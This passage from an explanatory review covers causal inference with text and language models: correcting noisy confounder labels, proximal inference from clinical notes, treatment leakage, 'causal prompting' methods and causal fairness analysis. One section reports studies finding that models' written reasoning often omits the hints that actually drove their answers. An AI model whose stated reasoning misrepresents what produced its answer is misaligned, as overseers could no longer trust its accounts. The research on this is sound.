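The formula in the third step works exactly in the genre example. The 20% errors reduce the correlation between genre and the subject's gender from 0.6 to 0.36. V_e is 0.16 and V_z is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so the estimate is 0.36 × √(1 + 0.16 / 0.09) = 0.6. The fourth step is less secure, because many different sets of flips produce the same correlation. (The paper lists the most confident predictions first, although its stated aim of flipping likely mistakes first requires the opposite order.)

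Matching brought the estimated correlation to within 0.1 of the truth, where the unrepaired labels had been off by as much as 0.4. For the largest shifts, it improved the location score by 10 to 15 points out of 100, close to the result with the recorded gender. The benefit depended on the quality of the gender classifier:

| F1 of the gender classifier | Variation without matching | Variation with matching |
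|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| 0.670 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.124 |

Location predictions were worse with matching than without it when F1 was below about 0.65. The simpler alternative of discarding people whose predicted gender was uncertain helped little and could remove half of the training data. On the smoking task, even adjustment using the recorded gender lowered the score by about 5 points when the correlation did not shift.

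As with the clinical notes, these scores measure robustness, not the accuracy of a causal estimate. The method also needs some people whose gender is known so that it can estimate the error rate. If the confounder is unrecorded for everyone, nobody can calculate that rate directly.

### Two imperfect labels in place of one

Proximal causal inference replaces the known error rate with a second imperfect label. It uses two proxies, Z and W, for the hidden confounder U. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, list the independence conditions, where X is the cause, Y the outcome and C the recorded confounders:

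- Z and W are independent given U and C.
- W and X are independent given U and C.
- Z and Y are independent given X, U and C.

*ProximalFM* (2026) explains that the proxy Z may be directly related to the cause, while the proxy W may directly influence the outcome. Both proxies must also vary enough with U, a condition called completeness. When U has two values, this condition is met if each proxy has at least two values and helps to predict U.

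The method looks for a bridge function h that satisfies

E[Y | x, z, c] = Σ_w h(x, w, c) P(w | x, z, c)

Every other quantity in this equation is observable. The effect then follows from

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_{w,c} h(x, w, c) P(w, c)

In the genre example, suppose two classifiers each mislabel 20% of the texts, and their errors are unrelated to each other, to gender and to vocabulary. The analyst would see these rates:

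| Subject | Z | Texts with leadership words | Texts where W is "business" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Business | 30% | 50% |
| Women | Family | 12.4% | 23.5% |
| Men | Business | 57.6% | 76.5% |
| Men | Family | 40% | 50% |

For women, the bridge function has to satisfy

- 0.5 × h(business) + 0.5 × h(family) = 30%
- 0.235 × h(business) + 0.765 × h(family) = 12.4%

The solution is h(business) = 63.3% and h(family) = −3.3%. These are not real rates, as the negative value shows. They are exaggerated so that W's mistakes cancel the exaggeration. Among true business texts about women, W is right 80% of the time, and 0.8 × 63.3% + 0.2 × (−3.3%) = 50%, the correct rate. For men, the two values are 73.3% and 6.7%. W labels half of the corpus "business", so the results are

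- women: 0.5 × 63.3% + 0.5 × (−3.3%) = 30%
- men: 0.5 × 73.3% + 0.5 × 6.7% = 40%

This is the true effect of 10 points, although the analyst didn't know the genre of any text. Each condition contributes to this result. Among texts about people of the same gender, Z is related to W and to the vocabulary only through genre, so a function that fits both values of Z also fits both genres. Because W has the same error rates for women and men, one set of weights is correct for both.

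If the second classifier copied the first, the equations would return the observed rates and the gap would be 27.6 points again. If both proxies were weak classifiers, with only 55% accuracy, the shares in the last column for women would be 47.3% and 46.7%, so close that a small sampling error could change the solution enormously. Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, considers such equations hard to solve reliably when the proxies have many dimensions, as text does. Jung's alternative learns a compact summary of the proxies that makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, without assigning proxies to the roles of Z and W.

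### Proxies from clinical notes

Chen and colleagues wanted to use this method when a hospital's tables omit a diagnosis but its notes hint at it. Their motivating example compares drugs that dissolve blood clots with drugs that thin the blood. An irregular heartbeat affects both the choice of drug and recovery, and it may be missing from the tables. They proposed asking language models for the diagnosis without giving them any labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot classification, and identified four pitfalls:

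- **Adjusting for one model's answers directly.** Any errors leave the back-door path through the true diagnosis partly open.
- **Using notes written after treatment.** The treatment or its outcome may have influenced such notes, so the proxies can violate the second or third condition.
- **Taking both proxies from the same note.** The wording of that note links their errors, which violates the first condition.
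- **Using the same model twice.** This is valid in theory if the two notes are independent given the diagnosis and the recorded confounders, but it gave biased estimates with real notes.

Chen and colleagues use two kinds of pre-treatment note and a different model for each. Their basic design assumes that the notes only record events and do not influence treatment.

Nobody can test the conditions directly without the diagnosis, so the researchers check the odds ratio between the two proxies, given the recorded confounders. If it is close to 1, at least one proxy probably contains little information about the diagnosis. If it is very high, the proxies probably share something besides the diagnosis. The researchers go ahead with the analysis only if the odds ratio's whole confidence interval lies between 1 and an upper limit, which they set at 2.

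In the first experiment, the "text" consisted of four simulated numbers and the true effect was 1.3:

| Models | Texts | Odds ratio of the proxies | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Separate | 1.35 to 1.42 | 1.304 | 1.209 to 1.394 |
| One | Same | About 10¹⁶ | 1.430 | 1.405 to 1.495 |
| Two | Separate | 1.82 to 1.94 | 1.343 | 1.273 to 1.425 |
| Two | Same | 7.90 to 8.41 | 1.407 | 1.376 to 1.479 |

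Both designs with separate texts passed the check and had intervals that included the true effect, but neither design with a single text did. However, one of the classifiers was trained on the true values of the confounder, so the experiment did not yet test zero-shot labels.

The second experiment used real notes and diagnoses from the MIMIC-III database, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Two older open models, Flan-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, answered whether each patient was likely to have the diagnosis. Because the researchers had the real diagnoses, they could calculate the odds ratio between the proxies given the diagnosis, which should be 1:

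| Diagnosis | Notes | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary atherosclerosis | Heart ultrasound and radiology | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| Congestive heart failure | Heart ultrasound and nursing | 2.07 | 1.16 |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | Radiology and nursing | 2.35 | 1.33 |

Using two models reduced the dependence every time. Of the two-model combinations, only the first two passed the check, and both gave intervals that contained the true effect. In the third, which failed, some patients had lung cancer, which was not recorded but influenced both kinds of note. The check also rejected a test with hypertension, where the two models were right for only 49% and 52% of patients.

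The experiment tested whether the proxies were independent of each other and linked to the diagnosis. It couldn't test whether real treatments or outcomes affect notes, since the simulation excluded this. The upper limit of 2 on the odds ratio is arbitrary. In the genre example, two valid classifiers would have an odds ratio of 4.5 at 80% accuracy and 20.8 at 90%. The limit therefore rejects good proxies along with dependent ones. One of the proxies that passed, OLMo's answers about heart failure, was right for 59% of patients, while always answering "no" would have been right for 65%.

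### When the text reveals the cause

A text that helps to predict a confounder may also contain traces of the cause. This is treatment leakage, which *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* defines as dependence between the text and the treatment even when the confounder is held fixed. The paper simulated documents in which some paragraphs reflected the treatment and others the confounder. The true effect was 5:

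| Adjustment | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The confounder itself | 5.5 |
| Neither the text nor the confounder | −2.3 |
| The whole text | −7.0 |
| The text without the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 |
| The text without the treatment and confounder paragraphs | −2.9 |

Adjusting for the whole text gave a worse estimate than ignoring it. The text can act as a collider, and it also predicted the treatment almost perfectly, which destroyed overlap. Removing the right paragraphs, a step the paper calls text distillation, brought the estimate close enough for its 95% interval to include 5. The simulation recorded which paragraphs to remove, but an analyst with real documents would have to guess.

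Using only early documents doesn't always prevent leakage. In *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference*, Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak (2026) imagine a doctor who writes on 1 January that a patient will receive a drug because of their condition, then gives it the next day. The note comes before the treatment but reveals it as clearly as a note from 3 January would. Daoud and colleagues describe the result as post-treatment bias. In a causal graph, the earlier note is a descendant of the decision to prescribe the drug, but not of the patient taking it. Either way, every patient with that note receives the drug, so there are no untreated patients with the same note to compare them with.

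Daoud and colleagues tested four automatic ways to remove leakage:

- delete passages that resemble known descriptions of the treatment
- delete passages that a classifier finds strongly predictive of the treatment
- remove the topics most closely associated with the treatment
- repeatedly remove the directions in a numerical representation of the text that best predict the treatment

The last three assume that direct traces of the treatment predict it better than traces of the confounder do. All four have a setting for how much to remove. In simulations with batches of 10,000 documents, moderate settings generally gave the least bias. Removing topics almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 0.5 for the other methods. If a text contains no leakage, all four methods can do harm, because the only treatment-related content they can remove is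 information about the confounder.

The researchers recommend varying the setting and treating the range of estimates as bounds on the effect. This shows whether the result is stable, but the true effect may lie outside the range. In the earlier simulation, removing nothing gave an estimate of −7.0 and removing too much gave −2.9, while the true effect was 5.

Leakage is unavoidable when the cause is itself part of the text. In the genre example, words such as "she" and "his" reveal the subject's gender. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) proposes masking the words that define the cause before a model learns its representation of the text. In one simulation with topic models, 99.98% of documents had an estimated probability of treatment below 0.1 or above 0.9 when the full representation was used. After masking, only 1.7% did. The bias of an estimator that weights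 documents by these probabilities fell from 0.090 to 0.009, with a true effect of 0.5.

In the same simulation, erasing everything that predicts the cause left a bias of 0.110, the same as with no adjustment, because a confounder also predicts the cause and so its information was erased too. In simulations based on Amazon reviews, masking reduced the bias from 0.151 to 0.029 when confounding was weak, but only from 0.235 to 0.100 when it was strong. In the leadership example, an analyst could mask names, pronouns and the leadership words themselves before predicting genre. This wouldn't hide subtler clues to gender, and some of the masked words may be useful evidence of genre.

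### When the labelling model shares the bias

*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to infer hidden confounders from text and tables. This poses a particular risk in research on bias, because the model inferring the confounders may have the bias that the researchers want to measure.

Suppose a model associates women with family life and men with business. It labels 40% of the business texts about women as "family" and 40% of the family texts about men as "business", and gets every other text right, for an accuracy of 92%. Adjusting for its labels gives 31.8% for women and 38.2% for men, a gap of 6.4 points. The true effect is 10 points, so the bias in the model's labels would lead the study to underestimate the bias in the corpus. Purely random errors, in contrast, made the gap too large.

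Using two such models in the proximal method would be worse. Even if their errors were otherwise independent, the method would give 43.3% for women and 26.7% for men, which reverses the direction of the effect. The stereotyped labels violate the condition that W is independent of gender given genre, since the method allows such errors only in Z.

Shared errors are a problem even if they have nothing to do with gender. If two classifiers each mislabel 20% of the texts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the proximal method gives a gap of 24 points. Evidence from other tasks suggests that such correlations are common:

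- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

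These studies tested forecasts and exam questions, not labels for genre or social background. With a yes-or-no label, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant figure is how often both mislabel the same text. Chen and colleagues' clinical results are closer evidence. In them, using a second model and a second note left only a weak dependence in the combinations that passed.

### Corrections with human labels or more models

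A random sample of reliable labels avoids assumptions about the model's errors. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe the main methods of this kind, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. Both use the model's labels for every text, then correct the result with the sample:

corrected total = total with model labels + Σ (expert's value − model's value) / sampling probability

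where the sum runs over the sampled texts. With 20% random errors, the classifier counted 48 business texts about women with leadership words, and the true number is 50. If an expert labels a random tenth of the corpus, the sample will contain on average 0.2 more true cases than predicted ones, and dividing by 0.1 gives the missing 2. The correction is right on average even if the model's errors follow a stereotype. But it can be noisy, since a single mistake in the sample changes this count by 10.

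*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that regressions with uncorrected model labels produced false effects in 30% to 38% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. One correction restored the 5% rate with only 100 human labels. But with 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed effects. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends that experts label 5% to 10% of a corpus. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping the model's probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, can make such a correction more precise.

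If no expert labels are available, Egami and Shin propose using at least three models. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are how often the true label is "yes" and two error rates for each model. If the models' errors are independent given the true label, the frequencies determine all seven unknowns, provided that each model is informative and at least one is known to say "yes" more often when the true label is "yes". The analyst can then rescale the labels so that their errors cancel on average. With the 20% error rates of the genre example, "business" would count as 1.33 and "family" as −0.33, which average to 1 among true business texts and 0 among true family texts.

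The method estimates error rates separately for different values of the recorded variables, including the cause, the outcome and features of the text. It can therefore correct for a model that mislabels women's business texts more often than men's. It fails if the models mislabel the same texts for a reason that those variables don't capture, such as a stereotype about women's writing that they all learned from similar corpora. Using more than three models allows a partial test of the independence assumption.

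Expert labels don't have this weakness, but they require an expert who can determine the true value. An expert can usually recognize a text's genre by reading it, but can rarely establish the writer's income or the access to resources that McMilin believes determined who entered the corpus.

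## Can the missing variable be bypassed through the model's written reasoning?

Front-door adjustment, another of Pearl's methods, needs a recorded mediator that carries the whole effect of the cause on the outcome, but it needs no information about the confounder. Several research groups have applied it to language models by treating a model's written reasoning as the mediator between prompt and answer. Models usually answer more questions correctly with these methods than with older ways of prompting, but this improvement is weak evidence that the methods have removed a hidden confounder.

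### How front-door adjustment works

Let M be the mediator and U an unrecorded confounder:

```
X  →  M  →  Y
X  ←  U  →  Y
```

M satisfies the front-door criterion if

- every directed path from X to Y passes through M,
- no back-door path from X to M is open, and
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The analyst estimates the effect in two stages. Between X and M, the only back-door path is X ← U → Y ← M, which the collider Y blocks, so P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). Between M and Y, the back-door path is M ← X ← U → Y, and adjusting for X blocks it. Combining the stages gives

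P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

where x′ runs over all the values of X in the population, not only the value x that the analyst is asking about.

Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference*, works through Pearl's example of smoking and lung cancer. The tobacco industry had suggested that a gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. Nobody has recorded the gene, but doctors can measure tar in the lungs. The invented figures cover 800 people:

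| | With tar | …with cancer | Without tar | …with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 380 | 57 (15%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Non-smokers | 20 | 19 (95%) | 380 | 342 (90%) |

Only 14.75% of the smokers have cancer, compared with 90.25% of the non-smokers, so smoking looks protective. But tar raises the cancer rate by 5 points in both groups. Half of the population smokes, which gives

- everyone has tar: 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 95% = 55%
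- nobody has tar: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%

Since 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have tar,

- everyone smokes: 0.95 × 55% + 0.05 × 50% = 54.75%
- nobody smokes: 0.05 × 55% + 0.95 × 50% = 50.25%

Smoking therefore raises the cancer rate by 4.5 points, assuming that it causes cancer only through tar and that the gene doesn't affect tar directly. The sum over x′ removes the confounding. If we used only the smokers' cancer rates, we would get 0.95 × 15% + 0.05 × 10% = 14.75%, which is the raw figure.

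### From sampled reasoning to an answer

*Causal Prompting* applies this method to a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that it writes before answering:

```
Prompt  →  Written reasoning  →  Answer
Prompt  ←  Hidden bias       →  Answer
```

The method has five steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model receives the question with a few solved examples and writes 40 drafts, with enough randomness to make them differ.
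2. **Clustering.** BERT converts each draft into an embedding, and a standard algorithm sorts the drafts into eight clusters. The draft nearest the centre of each cluster represents it.
3. **Weighting.** Each cluster's share of the 40 drafts serves as the estimate of P(reasoning | do(prompt)).
4. **Revision.** For each representative draft, the method finds training questions with similar faulty reasoning and shows the model both the faulty and the corrected versions. The model then revises the draft ten times. The share of revisions that reach an answer serves as the estimate of P(answer | do(reasoning)).
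5. **Choosing.** The method multiplies the two estimates, adds the products over the eight clusters and picks the answer with the highest total.

The revision step is meant to replace the sum over x′, which would require combining the same reasoning with every other prompt. That is impossible in practice because overlap fails: a model would hardly ever give the solution to one arithmetic problem in response to a different one. The method therefore keeps the question and varies only the examples. It also chooses the most similar examples, whereas the formula weights prompts by how common they are. Random examples would arguably be closer to the formula, but with Llama 3 they reduced accuracy on MATH from 62.8% to 53.0%. This suggests that relevant corrections matter more to the method's success than averaging over prompts.

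### Results on seven datasets

The experiments used three models that are now old: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and GPT-3.5. The strongest alternative was self-consistency, which samples 40 chains of thought and takes a majority vote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with voting, then with Causal Prompting:

| Dataset | Task | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 |
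|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 31.9 → 36.5 | 82.4 → 88.0 | 80.2 → 85.4 |
| MATH | Competition algebra | 6.3 → 8.8 | 56.6 → 62.8 | 58.4 → 70.2 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 49.3 → 52.2 | 52.7 → 58.5 | 41.6 → 58.2 |
| MuSiQue | Questions with three or more steps | 31.2 → 34.7 | 41.4 → 48.1 | 46.3 → 50.1 |
| ABSA | Opinion of one feature in a review | 53.7 → 67.6 | 75.9 → 79.1 | 74.6 → 80.1 |
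| NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 33.6 → 50.8 | 65.2 → 68.0 | 66.9 → 71.9 |
| FV | Checking a claim against evidence | 72.2 → 81.1 | 83.9 → 86.7 | 82.7 → 86.5 |

The last three datasets mix ordinary cases with altered ones designed to mislead a model that relies on superficial clues. For example, some altered reviews add the reviewer's opposite opinions about other features. With Llama 3, Causal Prompting scored slightly below voting on the ordinary reviews (79.8% against 80.6%) but above it on the altered ones (78.7% against 73.5%). This fits the claim that the method reduces reliance on irrelevant wording, but on NLI the gain on altered cases was only 1.5 points. None of the seven datasets measures whether a model treats women and men, or racial groups, differently.

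### What the later methods change

In July 2025, *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues) adapted the method to opinions that a reviewer implies without using emotional words, as in "The wait time was endless". Its version, CAPITAL, has the model identify the feature under discussion, infer the writer's opinion and then classify it. The clustering and weighting stay the same. On implicit opinions, Llama 3's F1 score rose from 67.8 with voting to 71.6 with CAPITAL for restaurant reviews, and from 65.7 to 73.7 for laptop reviews. With GPT-3.5, the gains were 15.8 points for restaurant reviews and 13.3 for laptop reviews.

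The second front-door condition fails if something affects both the prompt and the reasoning. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, published in August 2025, consider questions that come with documents and assume that the documents influence both. They use conditional front-door adjustment, which weakens two of the conditions by allowing a set of recorded variables W to help:

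- W blocks every back-door path from X to M.
- X and W together block every back-door path from M to Y.

W is the documents here. The full formula is

P(a | do(q)) = Σ_e P(e) Σ_c P(c | q, e) Σ_q′ P(a | c, q′, e) P(q′ | e)

for a question q, documents e, reasoning c and answer a. Zhao and colleagues then drop the sum over q′, because the question stays fixed while the model answers it. But this is the sum that removes the confounding. Without it, the reasoning cancels out and the formula reduces to Σ_e P(a | q, e) P(e), the ordinary probability of the answer averaged over documents. The same simplification would give the misleading 14.75% in the smoking example.

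Their program instead measures how sensitive the answer is to the documents. It finds five important names or terms in the documents and replaces four of them at a time, which produces five altered versions. The model then reasons from each version, and the program counts how many of the new chains of thought remain similar to the original but lead to a different answer. This could help to detect a model that ignores its evidence, but it isn't the probability in the formula.

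Averaged over four question-answering datasets, the percentage of exact answers was:

| Model | Voting | *Causal Prompting* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 48.4 |

The method was also less sensitive to noise than voting. Adding irrelevant material to the documents in one dataset lowered Llama 3's score by 0.8 points with the method and 4.1 points with voting.

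*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) uses a small classifier to sort each question by the type of reasoning it needs, which determines whether the method applies the standard or the conditional formula. The model writes short sketches instead of full chains of thought. These sketches usually have fewer than three steps, while ordinary chains often had more than six on datasets such as HotpotQA. The method needs only nine sketches, four clusters and three revised answers per cluster.

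With Llama 3, it scored higher than Causal Prompting on all seven datasets tested, by 10 points on GSM8K but by only 0.1 on MATH. With GPT-3.5, it scored higher on four, including StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 84.5% against 74.0%. It did worse on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA and about the same on MATH. Full chains of thought did better than sketches on MATH, CommonsenseQA and fact checking, so shortening the reasoning loses some accuracy.

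The choice between the formulas has little effect on these results. In the conditional version, Li and colleagues keep the documents fixed and multiply every answer's total by the same number, the probability of those documents. This can't change which answer has the highest total, so both formulas pick the same answer from the same drafts.

### Can a fixed bias be a confounder?

These papers describe the hidden variable, U, as a bias that the model absorbed in training, but the weights that contain this bias are the same for every prompt in a test. A variable that never changes can't create an association between prompts and answers. With only one value of U, the back-door adjustment formula has a single term, so P(a | do(x)) = P(a | x). The bias shapes the prompt's effect but doesn't confound it. If a model completes a sentence about an engineer with "he" 90% of the time, that 90% is the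 prompt's effect on this model, and even a perfect estimate of it would include the stereotype.

The tester also chooses the whole prompt, which rules out confounding in another way. Ren and colleagues justify their formula by calling intervention on the prompt "impossible", but when they estimate the formula's first part, they explain that the intervention is feasible because they control everything in the prompt.

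The best reply is to treat U as a property that varies from question to question. *Causal Prompting* supports this reading when it describes U as a "latent concept" that the model may follow instead of its written reasoning. For example, some questions may be about subjects that the training corpus discusses in stereotyped terms. Writers may phrase those questions differently, and the model may answer them differently:

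```
Phrase in the question  ←  Subject  →  Answer
```

This is real confounding, but as with Anna's and Ben's names, it concerns only one attribute of the prompt. These methods are meant to estimate the effect of the whole prompt, which the subject can't confound. Estimating the effect of the phrase would require comparing many questions with and without it, but these methods pick an answer to one question at a time.

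Even on this reading, the subject probably also influences the written reasoning. *Causal Prompting* says it ignores the confounders of the reasoning to simplify the graph, and its appendix acknowledges that an arrow from U to the reasoning is possible. *FACT-E* (2026), which proposes a way to score chains of thought, includes an arrow from the model's internal knowledge to the reasoning. If U affects the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, the last two front-door conditions both fail.

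In an invented example, half of the questions are on subjects that lead the model to a stereotyped answer, and the other half are not. A certain phrase appears in 80% of the questions in the first half and 20% in the second. A stereotyped argument appears in the written reasoning at the same rates, independently of the phrase within each half. Neither the phrase nor the argument affects the answer. Questions with the phrase still get stereotyped answers 60 percentage points more often than questions without it. Front-door adjustment reduces this gap to about 16 points, although the true effect is zero.

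*Causal Prompting* and Li and colleagues both defend the simpler graph by observing that models often start reasoning correctly and go wrong at the last step. A worked example in *Causal Prompting* doesn't fit this defence. A merchant can buy $5,000 of jewellery, which will gain 2.5% in value, or $8,000 of gadgets, which will gain 1.2%. The jewellery is more profitable, earning $125. In the faulty drafts, the model makes its mistake in the written reasoning, where it chooses the gadgets because their total value is higher. It then calculates their profit correctly and answers $96.

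### Does the written reasoning carry the whole effect?

The first front-door condition requires the prompt to affect the answer only through the written reasoning. But a language model can still read the prompt while it writes the answer, so the prompt may also affect the answer directly. In the revision step of *Causal Prompting*, the model receives both the question and the draft.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the model mentions the hint when it follows it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarizes tests in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, mentioned the hints they used in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a study of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7%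 to 89.9% and the training method predicted it better than model size did. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness also depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning.

Failing to mention a hint does not by itself violate the front-door condition, because an unmentioned hint could still change the written calculation, which could then determine the answer. Experiments that edit the reasoning are more relevant because they carry out do(reasoning). *Breaking the Chain* (2026) had models fill in an intermediate structure before giving a grade or a verdict, then changed that structure. The original structures usually agreed with the final answers, but the models did not reliably revise their answers to match the edits. On one fact-checking dataset, the models averaged 0.82 without any intermediate structure, which suggests that they could get the verdict directly from the claim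 and the evidence. Edits were also better at disturbing an existing answer than at repairing a wrong one.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains of thought to see whether they carry through to the rest of the output. It reports that models sometimes bypass the reasoning, and that the reasoning's causal role depends on task difficulty. A chain of thought might therefore be close to a full mediator for some problems, but a method that applies one graph to arithmetic, reviews and fact checking assumes it is a full mediator for all of them.

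There is also evidence, which *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites, that models can settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. The graph would then be

```
Prompt  →  Internal decision  →  Answer
Internal decision  →  Written reasoning
```

The internal decision comes after the prompt, so it mediates the prompt's effect rather than confounding it. But it causes both the reasoning and the answer, and none of the prompt's effect on the answer passes through the reasoning. As *Breaking the Chain* points out, an intermediate step can improve performance without being the causal basis of the answer. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the front-door conditions hold.

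### Do these methods do more than vote?

*Causal Prompting* needs up to 120 outputs per question (40 drafts and 80 revisions), whereas voting used 40. The paper also compared them with equal compute, using up to 100 votes. Voting levelled off while Causal Prompting kept improving, which is good evidence that the gains don't come only from more sampling.

However, the two methods are closely related. Each cluster's weight is its share of the original drafts. If the revisions left the mix of answers within each cluster unchanged, the weighted total for an answer would equal its share of the 40 votes. Any improvement over voting must come from the revisions or from using one draft to represent a whole cluster.

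In the merchant example, the vote among the 40 drafts was 19 for $96, 18 for the correct $125, and three for other answers. After clustering, six of the eight representatives gave $125, and their clusters contained 33 of the drafts. Only 18 drafts had given $125, so at least 15 of those 33 had given a different answer. Choosing representatives raised the support for $125 from 45% to 82.5%, and the revisions then lowered it to 75.5%. The method found the right answer because the clusters mixed right and wrong drafts and most of the representatives happened to be right, not because it blocked a back-door path.

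The researchers treat the weights as an essential part of the causal estimate, because giving all 80 revised answers an equal vote lowered Llama 3's accuracy on MATH from 62.8% to 45.1%. But the equal vote also did worse than ordinary voting, which scored 56.6%. It gives a cluster with one draft as much influence as a cluster with 15, so it discards the number of drafts in each cluster, which ordinary voting relies on and the weights restore.

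The main results also depend on a threshold, because the method revises the drafts only if the leading answer's share of the votes falls below it. The paper reports results at the best threshold for each model and dataset, from 0.1 to 1, which probably makes them too optimistic. Revising the drafts for every question significantly reduced accuracy on the three language-understanding tasks. The researchers explain that the faulty and corrected examples usually have opposite labels, which can lead the model to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A valid adjustment for confounding should not have to be limited to questions where the model is uncertain.

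The original method looks weaker in Zhao and colleagues' table, where its average advantage over voting was only 0.7 to 1.6 points. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, the advantage was 0.1 points, compared with 16.6 in the original paper. GPT-3.5 had answered just 2.1% of the questions correctly without written reasoning in the original paper, which suggests that it had trouble with the answer format. With Llama 3 on HotpotQA, the advantage was 6.4 points, about as large as in the original paper.

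Li and colleagues' comparison with voting is harder to interpret. Their version of Llama 3 scored 30.8% on GSM8K with voting, lower than the 38.1% from a single chain of thought and far below the 82.4% reported in *Causal Prompting*. With Ministral 3B, the smallest model they tested, voting beat their method on MATH, 40.1% to 37.9%.

A fairer test would let the model revise its drafts using the same corrected examples, then take a simple majority vote. Ren and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama 3. On all laptop reviews, the F1 score was 79.1 with ordinary voting, 85.0 with a majority vote over the revised answers and 87.1 with the full method. On restaurant reviews, the scores were 90.7, 92.4 and 94.6, in the same order. Clustering and revision therefore account for about three quarters of the gain on laptop reviews and just under half on restaurant reviews. Weighting by the original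 drafts accounts for the rest.

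## How do causal graphs separate kinds of group bias in current models?

The front-door methods are meant to produce correct answers. Researchers studying how models treat groups of people usually start from a gap, such as women earning less than men in the profiles a model writes, and look for the causal paths that produce it. A causal graph sorts these paths into three kinds: the direct path from the group to the outcome, paths through something the group affects, and back-door paths. How much of the gap seems to come from each kind depends on which variables the data contain.

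### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, proposed a template for such graphs, the standard fairness model. It has four sets of variables:

- X, the protected attribute, such as sex or race
- Z, background covariates that X does not affect, such as age
- W, mediators that X may affect, such as education
- Y, the outcome, such as salary

```
X  →  Y
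X  →  W  →  Y
X  ←  Unrecorded cause  →  Z  →  Y
Z  →  W
```

An analyst doesn't have to specify the arrows within Z or within W, so the template needs fewer assumptions than a full graph.

Plečko and Bareinboim connect the paths to discrimination law. The doctrine of disparate treatment forbids basing a decision on the attribute itself, which corresponds to the direct path. The doctrine of disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that harm a group, unless a "business necessity" justifies them. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, men were 14% more likely than women to be admitted. This gap would be unacceptable if applicants were rejected for being women, but it might be acceptable if it arose because women and men applied to different departments.

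An invented pool of job applicants shows how to split a gap. Of the men, 40% are under 35, and 40% of the men at every age have no degree. Both figures are 60% for the women. An older man with a degree has a 20% risk of a salary below $50,000. Being under 35 adds 20 points to the risk, having no degree adds 30 and being a woman adds 10. Starting from the men and changing one thing at a time gives these shares of low salaries:

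- the men as they are: 40%
- the same men if employers paid them as women, with their education unchanged: 50%
- the same men if they also had the education they would have had as women: 56%
- the women as they are: 60%

The 20-point gap therefore consists of a direct effect of 10 points, an indirect effect of 6 and a spurious effect of 4. In symbols, Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the outcome if X is x₁ on the direct path while the mediators take the values they would have under x₀. With x₀ for men and x₁ for women,

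- direct effect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₀) | x₀]
- indirect effect = E[Y(x₁) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀]
- spurious effect = E[Y(x₁) | x₁] − E[Y(x₁) | x₀]

The middle terms cancel when we add the three lines, which leaves the gap:

E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀] = direct + indirect + spurious

Many papers define the last two effects as the reverse change and subtract them. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also gives a version that starts from the other group, which can change the sizes of the effects. Suppose being a woman added 20 points to the risk for people without a degree and nothing for graduates. The direct effect would be 8 points using the men's education levels and 12 using the women's.

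*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the spurious effect travels along the back-door paths. In the example, the women are younger, and younger people earn less. These 4 points are called spurious because sex doesn't cause them, but the difference is real. Neither equal pay for equal work nor equal education would remove it.

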